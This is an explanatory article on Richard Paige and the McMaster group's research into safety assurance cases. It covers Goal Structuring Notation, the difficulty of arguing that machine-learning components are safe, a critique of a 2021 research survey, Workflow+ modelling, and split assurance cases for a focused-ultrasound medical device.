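# Richard Paige on safety arguments for machine-learning components in autonomous systems

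## Assurance cases, learned components and Paige's role

Richard Paige is a professor of software engineering at McMaster University. Since 2020 he has directed the McMaster Centre for Software Certification, which studies how to justify confidence in software that people's lives depend on. Much of his recent work concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has some property, such as safety, in a stated context. Regulators in parts of aviation, defence and nuclear power already require such arguments. They are harder to write for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems because these usually contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

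Paige has few publications on learned components, all co-written. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng, Lawford, Paige and Diskin, 2021) surveys research on machine learning in safety-critical systems and is his only paper directly about the subject. His other relevant papers describe general methods for building assurance cases. Some were written with cars in mind, but applying their methods to a learned component requires further interpretation.

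### A small assurance case

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a stated use and setting. Engineers call an assurance case for safety a safety case. A claim is any statement in the argument that needs support from further claims or from evidence. Evidence is any record the engineers offer as support, such as a test result, an analysis or a review.

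Take an invented shuttle bus that drives itself around a university campus. A very small safety case for its emergency braking could run like this:

- Goal G1 (the top claim): the shuttle's emergency braking is acceptably safe.
  - Context C1: the shuttle keeps to the campus route, in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 20 km/h.
  - Goal G2: the detector reports every pedestrian in or near the shuttle's path from at least 25 metres away.
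    - Solution Sn1: detector test results on labelled video from the route.
  - Goal G3: the shuttle stops within 10 metres of the detector's report.
    - Solution Sn2: stopping distances from a test track, with the shuttle fully loaded.

C1 limits the safety claim to the conditions in which the shuttle is meant to work, which engineers call its operational domain. The claim does not cover driving in fog at 50 km/h.

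The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that originated at the University of York in England in the early 1990s. In a GSN diagram, the three goals are rectangles and the two solutions are circles. A solution points to evidence rather than making a claim, so the standard calls for a noun phrase in the circle and a full sentence in the rectangle. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to its support, and a hollow-headed arrow runs from G1 across to its context. The rules forbid loops because they would let a claim support itself. An author can explain why G2 and G3 together should support G1 by placing a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, between G1 and the other two goals. Ovals hold assumptions, which the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and justifications, which give the reason for a claim or strategy.

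Context also applies to the goals below the one it is attached to. C1 is attached to G1, so it applies to G2 and G3 as well, and the author need not repeat "in daylight". A reader who misses this will take G2 for a much stronger claim than it is.

By placing G2 and G3 under G1, the author asserts that the two together are enough to establish G1, but in this case they aren't. The detector could report a pedestrian in good time and the braking controller could still lose the message while handling another task. The track tests might never have exercised that case, so a good reviewer would ask for another goal. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that GSN documents an argument but does not make it true. The diagram does make such a gap much easier for a reviewer to find than it would be in two hundred pages of prose.

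### How engineers make a learned component

The shuttle's detector would almost certainly be a neural network, which engineers build in stages that ordinary programming lacks. They start by preparing data, which for the shuttle means recording video along the route, cleaning it up, and having people draw a box around each pedestrian in each frame.

Training comes next. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the mathematics for supervised learning, the kind that uses labelled examples. The training set is a list of pairs

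$$T = (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$$

where each $x_i$ is an input, such as a video frame, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The assumption is that some unknown function $f$ produced the labels, so that $y = f(x)$. Training searches for a function $h$ that approximates $f$. A loss function measures how far $h$ is from the right answers, and the training program keeps adjusting the parameters of $h$ to bring the loss down. A single high-definition frame is a list of more than six million numbers (1920 × 1080 pixels, three colour values each), although engineers usually shrink or crop it first. Nobody knows how to write $f$ down as rules over six million numbers, which is why they turned to machine learning in the first place.

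A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that the detector will work on new frames, so engineers verify the trained model on separate data. If it fails under particular conditions, such as a low sun behind the pedestrian, they may collect more examples and train it again. Finally, they deploy the model by installing it on the shuttle's own computer, connected to the real camera and braking controller, and check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

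Even then, conditions can change after the data is collected. If students start riding electric scooters a year later, the detector will have to recognise people who travel faster than anyone in the recordings and stand differently. This difference between the data used in development and the data the system receives in use is called distribution shift.

### Why the usual argument breaks

The braking controller, by contrast, is ordinary software. An engineer writes a requirement that it command full braking within 0.2 seconds of the detector reporting a pedestrian within 25 metres. A designer assigns the requirement to a module, a programmer writes a few lines of code, and a tester writes a test labelled with the requirement's number. These documents, programs and results are work products, and the recorded links between them give the project traceability. A reviewer can follow the links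 down to check that the code covers every requirement, or up to look for code that isn't based on any requirement. If a test fails, a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it.

For the detector, the reviewer has a requirement, such as G2, and a test result, but the code in between is nearly useless. The program that runs the network is generic and would detect cats if given other parameters. Training sets the parameters, often millions of them, and no single one corresponds to "pedestrians at 25 metres". Paterson and colleagues describe a representative data set as taking the place of the detailed specification. But a data set contains only examples. If the recordings include no wheelchair users, nobody has specified how the detector should respond to them, and quite possibly nobody has noticed the gap.

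Askarpour and colleagues conclude that current standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and ISO 10218 for robots, are inadequate for systems of this kind because developers do not derive learned components from requirements or a traceable design. This slightly overstates the problem with requirements, since a developer can write G2 down and test against it. But a reviewer can no longer see how the requirement became behaviour.

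A reviewer can also reason from a controller's readable rules to cases nobody tested, whereas testing a detector only estimates how often it fails on inputs like the test images. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent test images without a miss ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$), and neighbouring video frames are far from independent.

An error rate also does not show which errors are dangerous. Paterson and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector as their worked example. It may miss a stop sign, so the car enters a junction at speed, or it may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It may also read a sign correctly but misjudge its location. A car on a motorway could then obey a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the next exit, and stop abruptly on the main carriageway. A table of test scores might count each of these as one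 error. How dangerous each one is depends on the vehicle and the road, so the safety argument has to cover the whole system and not the network alone.

### Model-driven engineering and Paige's career

Paige came to assurance from model-driven engineering, in which engineers describe a system in structured, machine-readable models. Each model conforms to a metamodel, which defines the elements and links the model may contain. Programs then check the models, transform one into another, and generate code or documents from them.

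Richard Paige took his first degree at McMaster University and his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1997, according to his McMaster faculty profile, *Dr. Richard Paige*. He taught at York University in Toronto until 2001, then worked full-time at the unrelated University of York in England until the end of 2018. He joined McMaster in January 2019. At the University of York, he belonged to the team that developed Epsilon, a set of languages and tools for managing models, whose users include Rolls-Royce and NASA. He writes in the profile that he likes automating tasks that are "error-prone, repetitive and tedious", a description that also fits keeping a large assurance case up to date by hand.

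Paige's interest in safety evidence dates back to at least 2005. On an older home page, *Richard Paige*, he mentions work that year with the British defence company QinetiQ that compared the benefits of proof and testing under DO-178B, a standard for aviation software. He also lists SECT-AIR, a British project to generate assurance cases automatically from models.

In *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, a paper from Paige's York years, Hawkins, Habli, Kolovos, Paige and Kelly (2015) show how this works in practice. They complain that assurance cases are large, that engineers build them by hand, and that the links to the design are often implicit. Their remedy is to store the argument itself as a model. An engineer writes a reusable argument pattern with blanks in it, such as a claim about a system function with the function's name left open. A second model, the weaving model, records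 which kind of element in which design model belongs in each blank. A program then uses the weaving model to fill in the blanks from the design models and writes out the finished argument. If the pattern calls for one claim per component, the program writes a copy of the claim for each one.

They tried this on a controller that encrypts messages passing from a trusted network to an untrusted one. The controller's design already existed as a machine-readable model. Without such a model, a person has to fill in the blank.

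That controller contained no learned component. The method would presumably work with one, since it requires only that every source of information have a defined metamodel, and an engineer can define metamodels for data sets and training runs as well as for software modules. The program would then put the right data set's name into the right claim, but it could not determine whether the data set is any good.

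Paige now directs McSCert, a centre that works on that kind of question. Alan Wassyng and Mark Lawford, both frequent co-authors of his, were among its founders in 2009. McSCert points out that certifiers typically approve critical software because a rigorous process produced it, and holds that process alone cannot guarantee safety. It wants evidence from the code and its accompanying artefacts. A learned component's code contains little of that evidence, so most of it must come from the data, the training records and the test results.

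### Who wrote what

The papers that bear on the subject and have Paige among their authors are these:

- *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (2015), by Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Dimitris Kolovos, Paige and Tim Kelly.
- *Systematic Evaluation of (Safety) Assurance Cases* (2020), by Chowdhury, Wassyng, Paige and Lawford, on how to judge a finished case.
- *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021), by Mehrnoosh Askarpour, Wassyng, Lawford, Paige and Zinovy Diskin.
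- *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), by Annable, Bayzat, Diskin, Lawford, Paige and Wassyng.
- *Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (2022), by Annable, Chiang, Lawford, Paige and Wassyng.
- *Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+* (2023), by the same five.
- *Linking Medical Device Assurance Cases* (2025), by de Moraes Machado, Lawford, Paige and Wassyng.
- *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments* (2026), by Annable, Lawford, Paige and Wassyng.

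Paige is not the first author of any of these papers. Nicholas Annable, the first author of four, was a doctoral student at the centre, and Wassyng and Lawford co-wrote every paper from the McMaster years, so it is safer to credit the methods to the group than to Paige. This matters most for Workflow+, the group's way of modelling a development process and deriving an assurance case from the model. Diskin, Annable, Wassyng and Lawford set it out without him in *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (2019).

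Paige can also be confused with Richard Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, a University of York method for building the safety case of a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi, Jia, Calinescu and Habli published the first version, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, in February 2021, and the same six people wrote the 2025 journal paper on traffic signs and training sets. Hawkins and Paige worked in the same department and co-wrote the 2015 paper on weaving with Habli. But Paige did not co-write AMLAS, and he had been at McMaster for two years when it came out.

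## What the 2021 survey found about machine-learning safety research

Askarpour and colleagues began the 2021 survey with what they call "an uneasy feeling". They hypothesized that engineers were rushing to put machine learning into safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, without properly examining whether it introduced dangers that nobody could yet detect or reduce. They tested this indirectly by counting research papers, reasoning that the hypothesis would seem right if far more people were publishing on how to use machine learning in such systems than on whether the result was safe.

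They sorted the papers into three classes:

- C1 is the use of machine learning to design a safety-critical system. A paper on training a better pedestrian detector for the campus shuttle would belong here.
- C2 is the safety of systems that contain learned components, such as a study of how often the detector misses people in low sun and what the shuttle should do about it.
- C3 is the use of machine learning to analyse safety, whether or not the system contains a learned component. An example is a program that searches old accident reports for the shuttle route's most dangerous junction.

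The hypothesis depends on comparing C1 with C2. Askarpour and colleagues hoped to find equal effort in all three classes but did not expect to. Equal effort may not be the right target, since one good method for testing detectors could serve a hundred different detectors. A very large gap in effort would still be worrying.

### How they counted

Askarpour and colleagues went through what 16 journals and conferences (five in safety, five in software engineering and six in machine learning) published from 2015 to 2020. They chose this over a keyword search of a database such as Google Scholar, the usual method for literature reviews, because machine learning goes by so many names that any list of keywords would miss some.

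The 2021 survey still depended largely on keywords to select papers. The researchers examined a paper only if its title contained "safety", "certification", "assurance" or "risk" as well as a machine-learning term. They then read abstracts and introductions, scanned the remaining papers in full, and added relevant papers they already knew of.

This gave them 140 papers, with 38 in C1, 36 in C2 and 74 in C3. Eight papers are counted in two classes. They had expected a gap between C1 and C2 but did not find one, and they called the result "too good to be true".

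They also broke the counts down by research community:

| Venues | C1: design with machine learning | C2: safety of learned components | C3: safety analysis by machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |
| Sum of the rows | 41 | 41 | 76 |
| Total given in the text | 38 | 36 | 74 |

The last two rows should agree. Eight papers fall into two classes, which explains the increase from 140 to 148 but not the table's total of 158. No paper can have been counted under two communities either, because each venue belongs to only one. Elsewhere, Askarpour and colleagues write that C2 has had more papers than C1, but the counts are either 36 for C2 and 38 for C1, or 41 for each.

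These are small discrepancies, but the gap between C1 and C2 is only two papers, so a few mistakes are enough to reverse it. The published list of papers suggests there were some, because it seems to put six papers from the journal *Safety Science* under C1, including a statistical model of bicycle crashes near bike lanes and a study of train derailments in extreme weather. Both use statistics to analyse accidents, which sounds much more like C3. Moving all six would leave C1 with 32 papers, fewer than C2.

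Some C2 papers are missing or misplaced too. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* seems to be listed under C3, although it is about the safety of a learned component. In their introduction, Askarpour and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Salay, Angus and Czarnecki on analysing the safety of perception components in automated driving. It appeared at one of the 16 venues but was not counted, probably because its title contains no machine-learning term. A 2020 paper by Kaur and colleagues on assurance case patterns for systems with deep neural networks is also absent, although it appeared at SAFECOMP, a safety conference on the list, and its title passes the filter. So 36 is probably too low for C2.

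The search terms also somewhat inflated C3's large lead. They included "Bayesian networks" and "Markov process" as machine-learning terms, though safety analysts were using both long before the recent machine-learning boom. Many C3 papers are risk analyses of this older kind, on subjects such as corroding gas pipelines and the transport of dangerous goods by rail.

### Whether machine-learning researchers ignored safety

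Askarpour and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning and software engineering communities "tend to ignore the impact of ML on safety". Their table does not support this very well. The machine-learning venues published 19 C2 papers, more than the safety venues did, and the software engineering venues published more C2 than C1 papers.

The claim is easier to defend if it is about proportions. Machine learning is the only community in the table with more C1 papers than C2 papers. Its 19 papers, from six venues over six years, are also a tiny share of its conference papers, since NeurIPS alone was accepting more than a thousand a year by the end of the period. But Askarpour and colleagues do not report how many papers each venue published in total, which is needed to compare the communities' shares.

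Another review, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), gives a fuller picture of almost the same years. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues searched seven databases for papers from January 2015 to September 2020, concentrating on transport, and narrowed 13,464 results to 217 papers. The best-represented venues were the mainstream machine-learning and computer-vision conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and CVPR. CVPR was not on the list of the 2021 survey discussed above.

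Tambon and colleagues accepted any general technique that might help with certification, so their 217 papers are not directly comparable with the 36 in C2. Many are about robustness, meaning how well a model performs on inputs unlike its training data. The most common test data were standard image collections such as handwritten digits. Only 14 papers proposed a way of certifying a safety-critical system directly. Machine-learning researchers were therefore doing a lot of work relevant to safety, but little of it dealt with a particular vehicle or a standard the vehicle had to meet.

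A similar concern motivated the survey, and it has persisted. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds "minimal interaction" between the machine-learning and safety engineering communities. Its committee adds that much machine-learning research still evaluates models only on their accuracy at a given task. This is an expert panel's judgement, not a count of papers, so it supports the concern but does not confirm the survey's figures.

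### The two transport conferences

Askarpour and colleagues attributed the missing gap to the safety-keyword filter, which was biased against C1. A paper on training a network to recognise pedestrians belongs in C1 but may never use the word "safety", so the filter would exclude it. C2 papers are about safety and usually have one of the keywords in their titles.

To test this, they added the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium and the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, where they considered safety inherent in the subject. They dropped the safety keywords and searched only for machine-learning terms. This time they found a large gap. The Intelligent Vehicles Symposium had no C2 papers in six years, and the other conference had only "a couple". These results are separate from the 140 papers.

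The explanation is convincing, but the count of zero is doubtful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) describe a program that learns by trial and error to drive through intersections. They provide safety guarantees with a model checker, a tool that tests a mathematical model of a system against stated requirements. A later paper on automated driving, *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022), lists it among the proceedings of the 2019 Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. Askarpour and colleagues counted several NeurIPS papers on safe reinforcement learning as C2, and by that standard this paper should be C2 too, although one could call it C1 because it presents a new learned driver.

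The search could also have missed papers whose titles don't name a machine-learning technique, such as "Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving" from the 2018 symposium. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), a survey of ways to catch a learned component's mistakes during operation, cites that paper.

The choice of venues is a bigger problem than a couple of missed papers, which would not close the gap. People who study the safety of learned components in cars may publish somewhere else. Twelve of the survey's C2 papers come from SAFECOMP, and four of those mention automated driving or automotive applications in their titles. Askarpour and colleagues conclude that almost all the effort in the automotive field was going into C1 and C3, "if our selected publication venues are representative". The venues probably weren't representative for C2, but the result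 still suggests that an engineer who followed only the Intelligent Vehicles Symposium would have seen very little research on whether learned components were safe.

### The hazards and the complaint about standards

The survey also includes an ontology of the field, which is a diagram of concepts and the relations between them. Part of it lists ways a learned component can become unsafe, drawing on an earlier overview by Faria.

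Several of these concern the training data. There may be too little of it, or it may be invalid, as when people labelling the shuttle's video draw boxes around statues. The mix of examples may be wrong from the start, or distribution shift may make it wrong later. Feature selection, the choice of which input properties the model uses, can also cause problems. If engineers discard colour to save computing time, the detector can no longer use the orange of a road worker's jacket.

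Other hazards come from what the model learns. An overfitted detector has learned the peculiarities of its training video, so it performs well on those frames and badly on new ones. More broadly, any mismatch between the model's generalisations and the real world can lead to unsafe behaviour. The diagram connects this mismatch to policies, the rules a system uses to choose its actions, and to the limits engineers set on what a system may try while learning by trial and error.

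A reviewer can use the list to check whether a safety case deals with each hazard, but it does not rank the hazards or explain how to test for them. The list is also not linked to the counts, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 36 C2 papers are about overfitting and how many about bad data. Askarpour and colleagues offer the diagram as part of a possible road map for research, which seems a fair description.

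Askarpour and colleagues' complaint that standards such as ISO 26262 do not suit learned components also doesn't depend on the counts. It appears in the introduction and rests on two cited papers. Tambon and colleagues reached much the same view that year, writing that no published standard specifically addressed the certification of machine learning. They did discuss ISO/PAS 21448, a partial exception that Askarpour and colleagues leave out. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as built but fails to recognise someone. But Tambon and colleagues found that it set no strict criteria for problems such as inputs far from the training data.

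Carmakers now have guidance written for learned components, which they lacked when the survey came out. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers artificial intelligence in mass-produced road vehicles, with a focus on machine learning. It describes properties of these systems that engineers can use to build a safety claim, but does not detail particular techniques such as deep neural networks. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

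### Research since 2020

Askarpour and colleagues are more optimistic at the end of the survey than at the start. They found that C2 papers increased in 2020, and conclude that their original hypothesis "would have been true prior to 2020". They make an exception for cars because of the two transport conferences.

The increase is visible at SAFECOMP, where the survey's list has one C2 paper from 2017, three from 2018, three from 2019 and five from 2020. These numbers are very small for dating a turning point. With only 36 C2 papers across 16 venues and six years, a single conference workshop could produce most of a year's rise.

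Later publications are better evidence that something had changed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on safety cases for artificial intelligence, selecting 112 studies from a search that ran to August 2025. By the dates in their list, 14 appeared before 2015, 18 from 2015 to 2020, and 80 from 2021 onwards, including 54 in 2024 and 2025. The average rose from three a year in the period covered by the 2021 survey to about seventeen a year afterwards.

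This does not mean that C2 research grew more than fivefold. Lee and colleagues looked for papers about structured safety arguments, which are only one part of C2, and kept a few older works unrelated to artificial intelligence. They also included preprints, which make up 35 of their 112 studies and which the 2021 survey excluded through its choice of venues. Many of the recent studies concern large language models, for example whether a model could help with a cyberattack, rather than vehicles or robots. Only five papers appear in both lists, all from SAFECOMP. Even so, the rise is steep enough to make the 2021 survey's counts a poor description of research today.

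The newer work also has weaknesses that a count of papers would not show. Lee and colleagues found that many arguments rest on a system being no worse than an existing one, without establishing how safe the existing one is. At most a tenth of the studies connect the claims in a safety case to monitoring of the system in use.

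## How Workflow+ and linked assurance cases organise an argument

The McMaster group has proposed two ways of organising an assurance case. Workflow+ came out of work with General Motors, and linked assurance cases, which divide one large argument into two smaller ones, out of work on a medical device. Some members of the group had criticised safety cases for years before working on either.

### The case against safety cases

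Wassyng and Lawford were among the critics. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010), Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues accept that software goes wrong in its own way, but ask whether this justifies regulating it differently from the products of classical engineering. They think a company needs a good process to develop good software, but that the process "should be irrelevant" to certifying the software, and that certifiers check the process because it is something they are able to check.

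Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues (2011), in *Software Certification*, asked whether there was a case against safety cases. One of their main points, as Diskin and colleagues summarise it, is that developers of safety-critical systems need prescriptive guidelines based on established foundations. People writing safety cases often decide afresh what to claim and how much evidence is enough, whereas bridge designers follow a published code that fixes the loads to allow for.

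### What a Workflow+ model contains

McSCert modelled General Motors' safety engineering process and extracts from the associated safety standards. The researchers first used GSN to write reusable arguments for the process, then developed Workflow+ as a completely new method.

A Workflow+ model is a diagram with boxes for process steps and for work products. Arrows show which work products each step uses and which it produces. Other lines connect each output to the inputs it came from, and these are the "plus" in the name. Engineers draw the model before development starts, as a metamodel that defines the steps, work products and links a project must have. During the project they record what they did in an instance of the metamodel, which lists the project's hazards, tests and reviews.

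*Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models* (Paige, Polack and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of hazard identification, an early step in the analysis that ISO 26262 requires. The input is a definition of the item under development, such as a braking system, with its functions and operating environment. The output is a set of hazards, which for brakes might include unintended hard braking. One review then checks that each hazard concerns the whole vehicle and not just a fault inside a component, and another checks that no hazard is missing. Each review sets a value to true or false.

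The metamodel also contains constraints. Some are structural, such as the requirement that the item definition list at least one function. Others require a review's result to be "true". A program can check both kinds, but for a review it can only confirm that somebody entered "true", not that the reviewer was right.

Workflow+ originally had no way to specify when a step could start or when it counted as finished. Paige and colleagues ran into this limitation during an industrial project and proposed adding contracts, which are conditions that must hold before and after a step. In their example, the review for missing hazards cannot start until reviewers have approved every hazard already on the list.

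### How claims follow from constraints

Diskin and colleagues illustrate the derivation with an example from the GSN standard, a control system with three hazards. Engineers give each hazard a safety integrity level of up to 4, which sets how rigorously they must guard against it. They then sort the hazards into groups and build a protection system for each group. H1 and H2 form a group at level 4, which gets the primary protection system, while H3, at level 2, gets the secondary one.

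The engineers have to eliminate H1, so they use formal verification to show that the system can never reach the hazardous state. H2 only has to be very unlikely, with a probability below $10^{-6}$. The engineers estimate this probability with a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Two structural constraints are enough to show that every hazard on the list has exactly one protection system. Each hazard must belong to exactly one group, and each group must have exactly one protection system. Tests and reviews are needed to establish whether the protection is any good. If someone assigns H3 level 2 when it should be level 4, the structural check still passes, and only a reviewer can catch the mistake.

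The claims then combine into larger ones:

$$A \land GP \Rightarrow HC, \qquad HC \land CV \Rightarrow HP, \qquad HI \land HP \Rightarrow SS$$

- A: the engineers have assigned the right levels and groups.
- GP: each group has a protection system developed to the right level.
- HC: a suitable protection system covers every identified hazard.
- CV: engineers have verified each of these protections, and reviewers have approved the results.
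- HP: the system is safe from every identified hazard.
- HI: the engineers have identified all the hazards.
- SS: the system is acceptably safe.

Experts derive these claims once, on the metamodel. Any project whose instance satisfies the starting constraints then also satisfies SS, provided every step of the derivation is sound.

Diskin and colleagues concede that the step to SS is a tautology, because if a hazard is anything that can make a system unsafe, a system protected against all hazards is safe by definition. The safety claim therefore depends on whether the company's process really finds hazards and deals with them. They propose to establish this by checking the process against a model of the relevant standards, regulations and expert knowledge, but they left the exact definition of that check for future work.

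HI is even weaker, because it depends on a reviewer marking it "true". Paige and colleagues write that there is no way to know whether a hazard is missing from the set. Checklists and brainstorming reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it.

Redrawing the example exposed mistakes in the original GSN diagram. The assumption that engineers had identified all the hazards had been attached to the wrong part of the argument since 2011. A single solution also supported the claims about both H2 and H3, although an analyst might do one fault tree well and the other badly. Tracing the data seems a sensible way to find such mistakes. But this is one textbook diagram, drawn mainly to illustrate the notation, and Diskin and colleagues had to supply the missing links from their own knowledge. A careful reader could have spotted the misplaced assumption without Workflow+.

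### Why system detail stays in the evidence

Three hazards make a readable argument. A real car has far more, and if each one brings its own set of claims, the argument becomes as complicated as the car. Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2024), in *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates*, found that system details cluttered the argument even in a toy example and made it harder to reuse. They divide the material like this:

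- The metamodel holds the plan, and the instance holds the record of how engineers carried it out.
- System details stay in the evidence. How engineers dealt with a hazard belongs in the hazard analysis, and a test's plan and results belong in the test documents.
- The argument holds only overall results, for example that every test passed and that each had an adequate plan. One claim covers all the tests, however many there are.
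- Context, assumptions and any reasoning that new facts might overturn go into small local arguments between a piece of evidence and the lowest claim it supports.

In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, Annable and colleagues present principles for structuring information about a system or its development for use in an argument. Engineers lack a workable, systematic way to generate sound and understandable arguments, and they tend to include unnecessary system details. The principles are meant to overcome both obstacles. Annable and colleagues explain them through Workflow+ but consider them relevant to assurance cases in general.

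For example, the campus shuttle's braking controller has a limit of 0.2 seconds. If the argument includes that number, someone has to edit the argument when the engineers tighten the limit to 0.15 seconds. If the argument instead claims that the controller passed an adequately planned test for every timing requirement, the wording doesn't need to change. The engineers still have to rerun the test, because the claim may no longer be true.

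A reviewer who reads only the argument learns that every test had an adequate plan, but not what the plans were. Annable and colleagues maintain in their 2024 slides that nothing is lost, since traceability links lead to the details. That is true only if the links are correct and reviewers follow them.

### Templates

Wassyng (2015), in *A Template for an Assurance Case*, describes a template as a single assurance case that works for a whole class of products, with placeholders for the evidence specific to each. His example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids to a patient.

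The US Food and Drug Administration had already recommended that makers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case when they apply for approval. In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues consider going further and making a template for such cases the standard. They object that existing standards often describe a device's development life cycle but not its acceptance criteria. A template could set those criteria before any manufacturer has a finished pump, which would make it harder to choose criteria just because the pump meets them.

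*Assurance Case Templates*, a McMaster thesis, offers ten principles for building assurance cases from existing safety and security standards. In *Generating Understandable and Reusable Safety Assurance Cases using Workflow+*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2024) argue that using Workflow+ metamodels as templates makes the arguments more compact and easier to reuse.

This approach depends on experience with similar products. Diskin and colleagues justify a safety process partly by what engineers have learned from comparable systems, and leave experts to analyse what is new. A template for infusion pumps can draw on decades of experience with pumps, but experts would have much less to put in a template for a product with few predecessors.

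### Following a design change

Suppose the engineers in the three-hazard example redesign the primary protection system. The system is linked to the development step that produced it, and the review of that step is now out of date, so claim GP reopens. The system is also linked to H1 and H2, the hazards it guards against. The engineers must repeat the formal verification for H1 and the fault tree analysis for H2, and reviewers must check both, so claim CV reopens too. HC, HP and SS depend on GP and CV, so they also reopen.

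The engineers can leave A unchanged because the hazards' levels and groups have not changed. They can also keep the fault tree for H3, which concerns the secondary system. This would have been harder to see in the original GSN diagram because H2 and H3 shared a solution. It is less certain that HI can stay the same, since a redesigned protection system might create a new hazard. The engineers could see this from the links only if the metamodel connected the system's design back to the hazard analysis.

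Paige and colleagues describe existing queries that find the parts of an assurance case a change might affect. The queries are conservative and can flag far too much, in the worst case a very large part of the argument. Paige and colleagues hope that contracts will narrow the search by specifying what each step actually depends on. However, a contract that omitted a real dependency would cause the search to miss a claim that needed reopening.

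Carmakers need this kind of analysis because they now update cars over the air. Each update creates a new variant of a vehicle with thousands of components, and no mechanic is there to check or undo it. Annable and colleagues believed in 2024 that an extended Workflow+ could handle this, but said they were "not quite there yet". They were still working on sharing arguments between product versions, tracking which physical component each piece of software runs on, and generating arguments semi-automatically.

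They also had not settled on how to combine the arguments from separate processes into one argument for the whole car. One candidate was the Overarching Properties, under which engineers show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm.

### Two linked cases for one medical device

In *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (2023), Deevy, de Moraes Machado, Paige and three colleagues propose dividing the assurance case itself. They worked with Arrayus Technologies, an Ontario company, on a machine that destroys diseased tissue by heating it with focused ultrasound, guided by magnetic resonance imaging. Doctors can use the machine for several conditions, including uterine fibroids and pancreatic cancer, and the same output can affect two patients differently,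 so a single argument would have to cover both the machine's behaviour and every patient's response to it.

Deevy and colleagues took the idea from the nuclear industry. Many countries require a nuclear plant's safety system to be separate from its control system, so that engineers can keep the safety system simple and certify it separately. At Arrayus, they split only the argument, not the machine itself.

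The technological assurance case treats the device as a machine that produces predictable outputs from given inputs. It has to show, for instance, that the transducers deliver ultrasound energy to a chosen point within specified limits. It also covers hazards that affect everyone who uses the machine, whatever the treatment.

The clinical assurance case covers how patients respond to a particular treatment, such as the one for fibroids. It lists the outputs the treatment needs and refers to the technological case to show that the machine provides them. The clinical case may refer to anything in the technological case, but the technological case must never refer to a clinical one. If doctors want to treat a different condition, the company can write a new clinical case without changing the technological case, as long as the machine can already produce the required outputs.

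The one-way rule makes it harder to trace the effects of changes to the machine. If Arrayus fitted new transducers that heated a slightly larger spot, it could update the technological case and show that the machine met its revised specification. But nothing in that case would identify the treatments that relied on the smaller spot.

In 2025, De Moraes Machado and colleagues identified the missing traceability between the two cases as a gap. They proposed TACTICS (Traceable Assurance Cases for Trustworthy Integrated Compliance and Safety), a method that includes a metamodel for trace links across several assurance cases. If a tool stored the links outside both cases, an engineer could start from the claim about the heated spot and find every clinical case that used it, without breaking the one-way rule. So far the proposal is conceptual and uses a technological and a clinical case for a medical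 system as its example.

In 2024, Health Canada approved the Arrayus machine for treating fibroids, according to Endovascular Today's *Arrayus' Focused Ultrasound System Approved in Canada for Uterine Fibroid Ablation* (2024). McSCert credits its project with helping Arrayus move closer to certification. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from one approval whether an undivided argument would have worked as well.

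### How well the methods answer the critics

Templates largely meet the demand for prescriptive guidance, at least for familiar products. Workflow+ is harder to reconcile with the view that certifiers should ignore process. Diskin and colleagues, including Wassyng and Lawford, call a system acceptably safe if the manufacturer's safety process is defined well enough for systems of that kind and carried out well enough. Wassyng and Lawford had written nine years earlier that process should be irrelevant.

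Diskin and colleagues admit that even following a process exactly may not guarantee a safe product, so they build product checks into the process, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. They also consider it unrealistic to reduce the safety of something as complex as a car to a finite list of measurements. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves a certifier depending heavily on the quality of the reviews.

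They also argue that GSN creates false confidence by imitating logical proof. The same criticism could be made of Workflow+, because an instance in which every review is marked "true" looks conclusive, and the formal derivation strengthens that impression.

They expected engineers to find workflow models natural to read as well. Paige and colleagues later reported several cases in which domain experts and Workflow+ users understood the same model differently.

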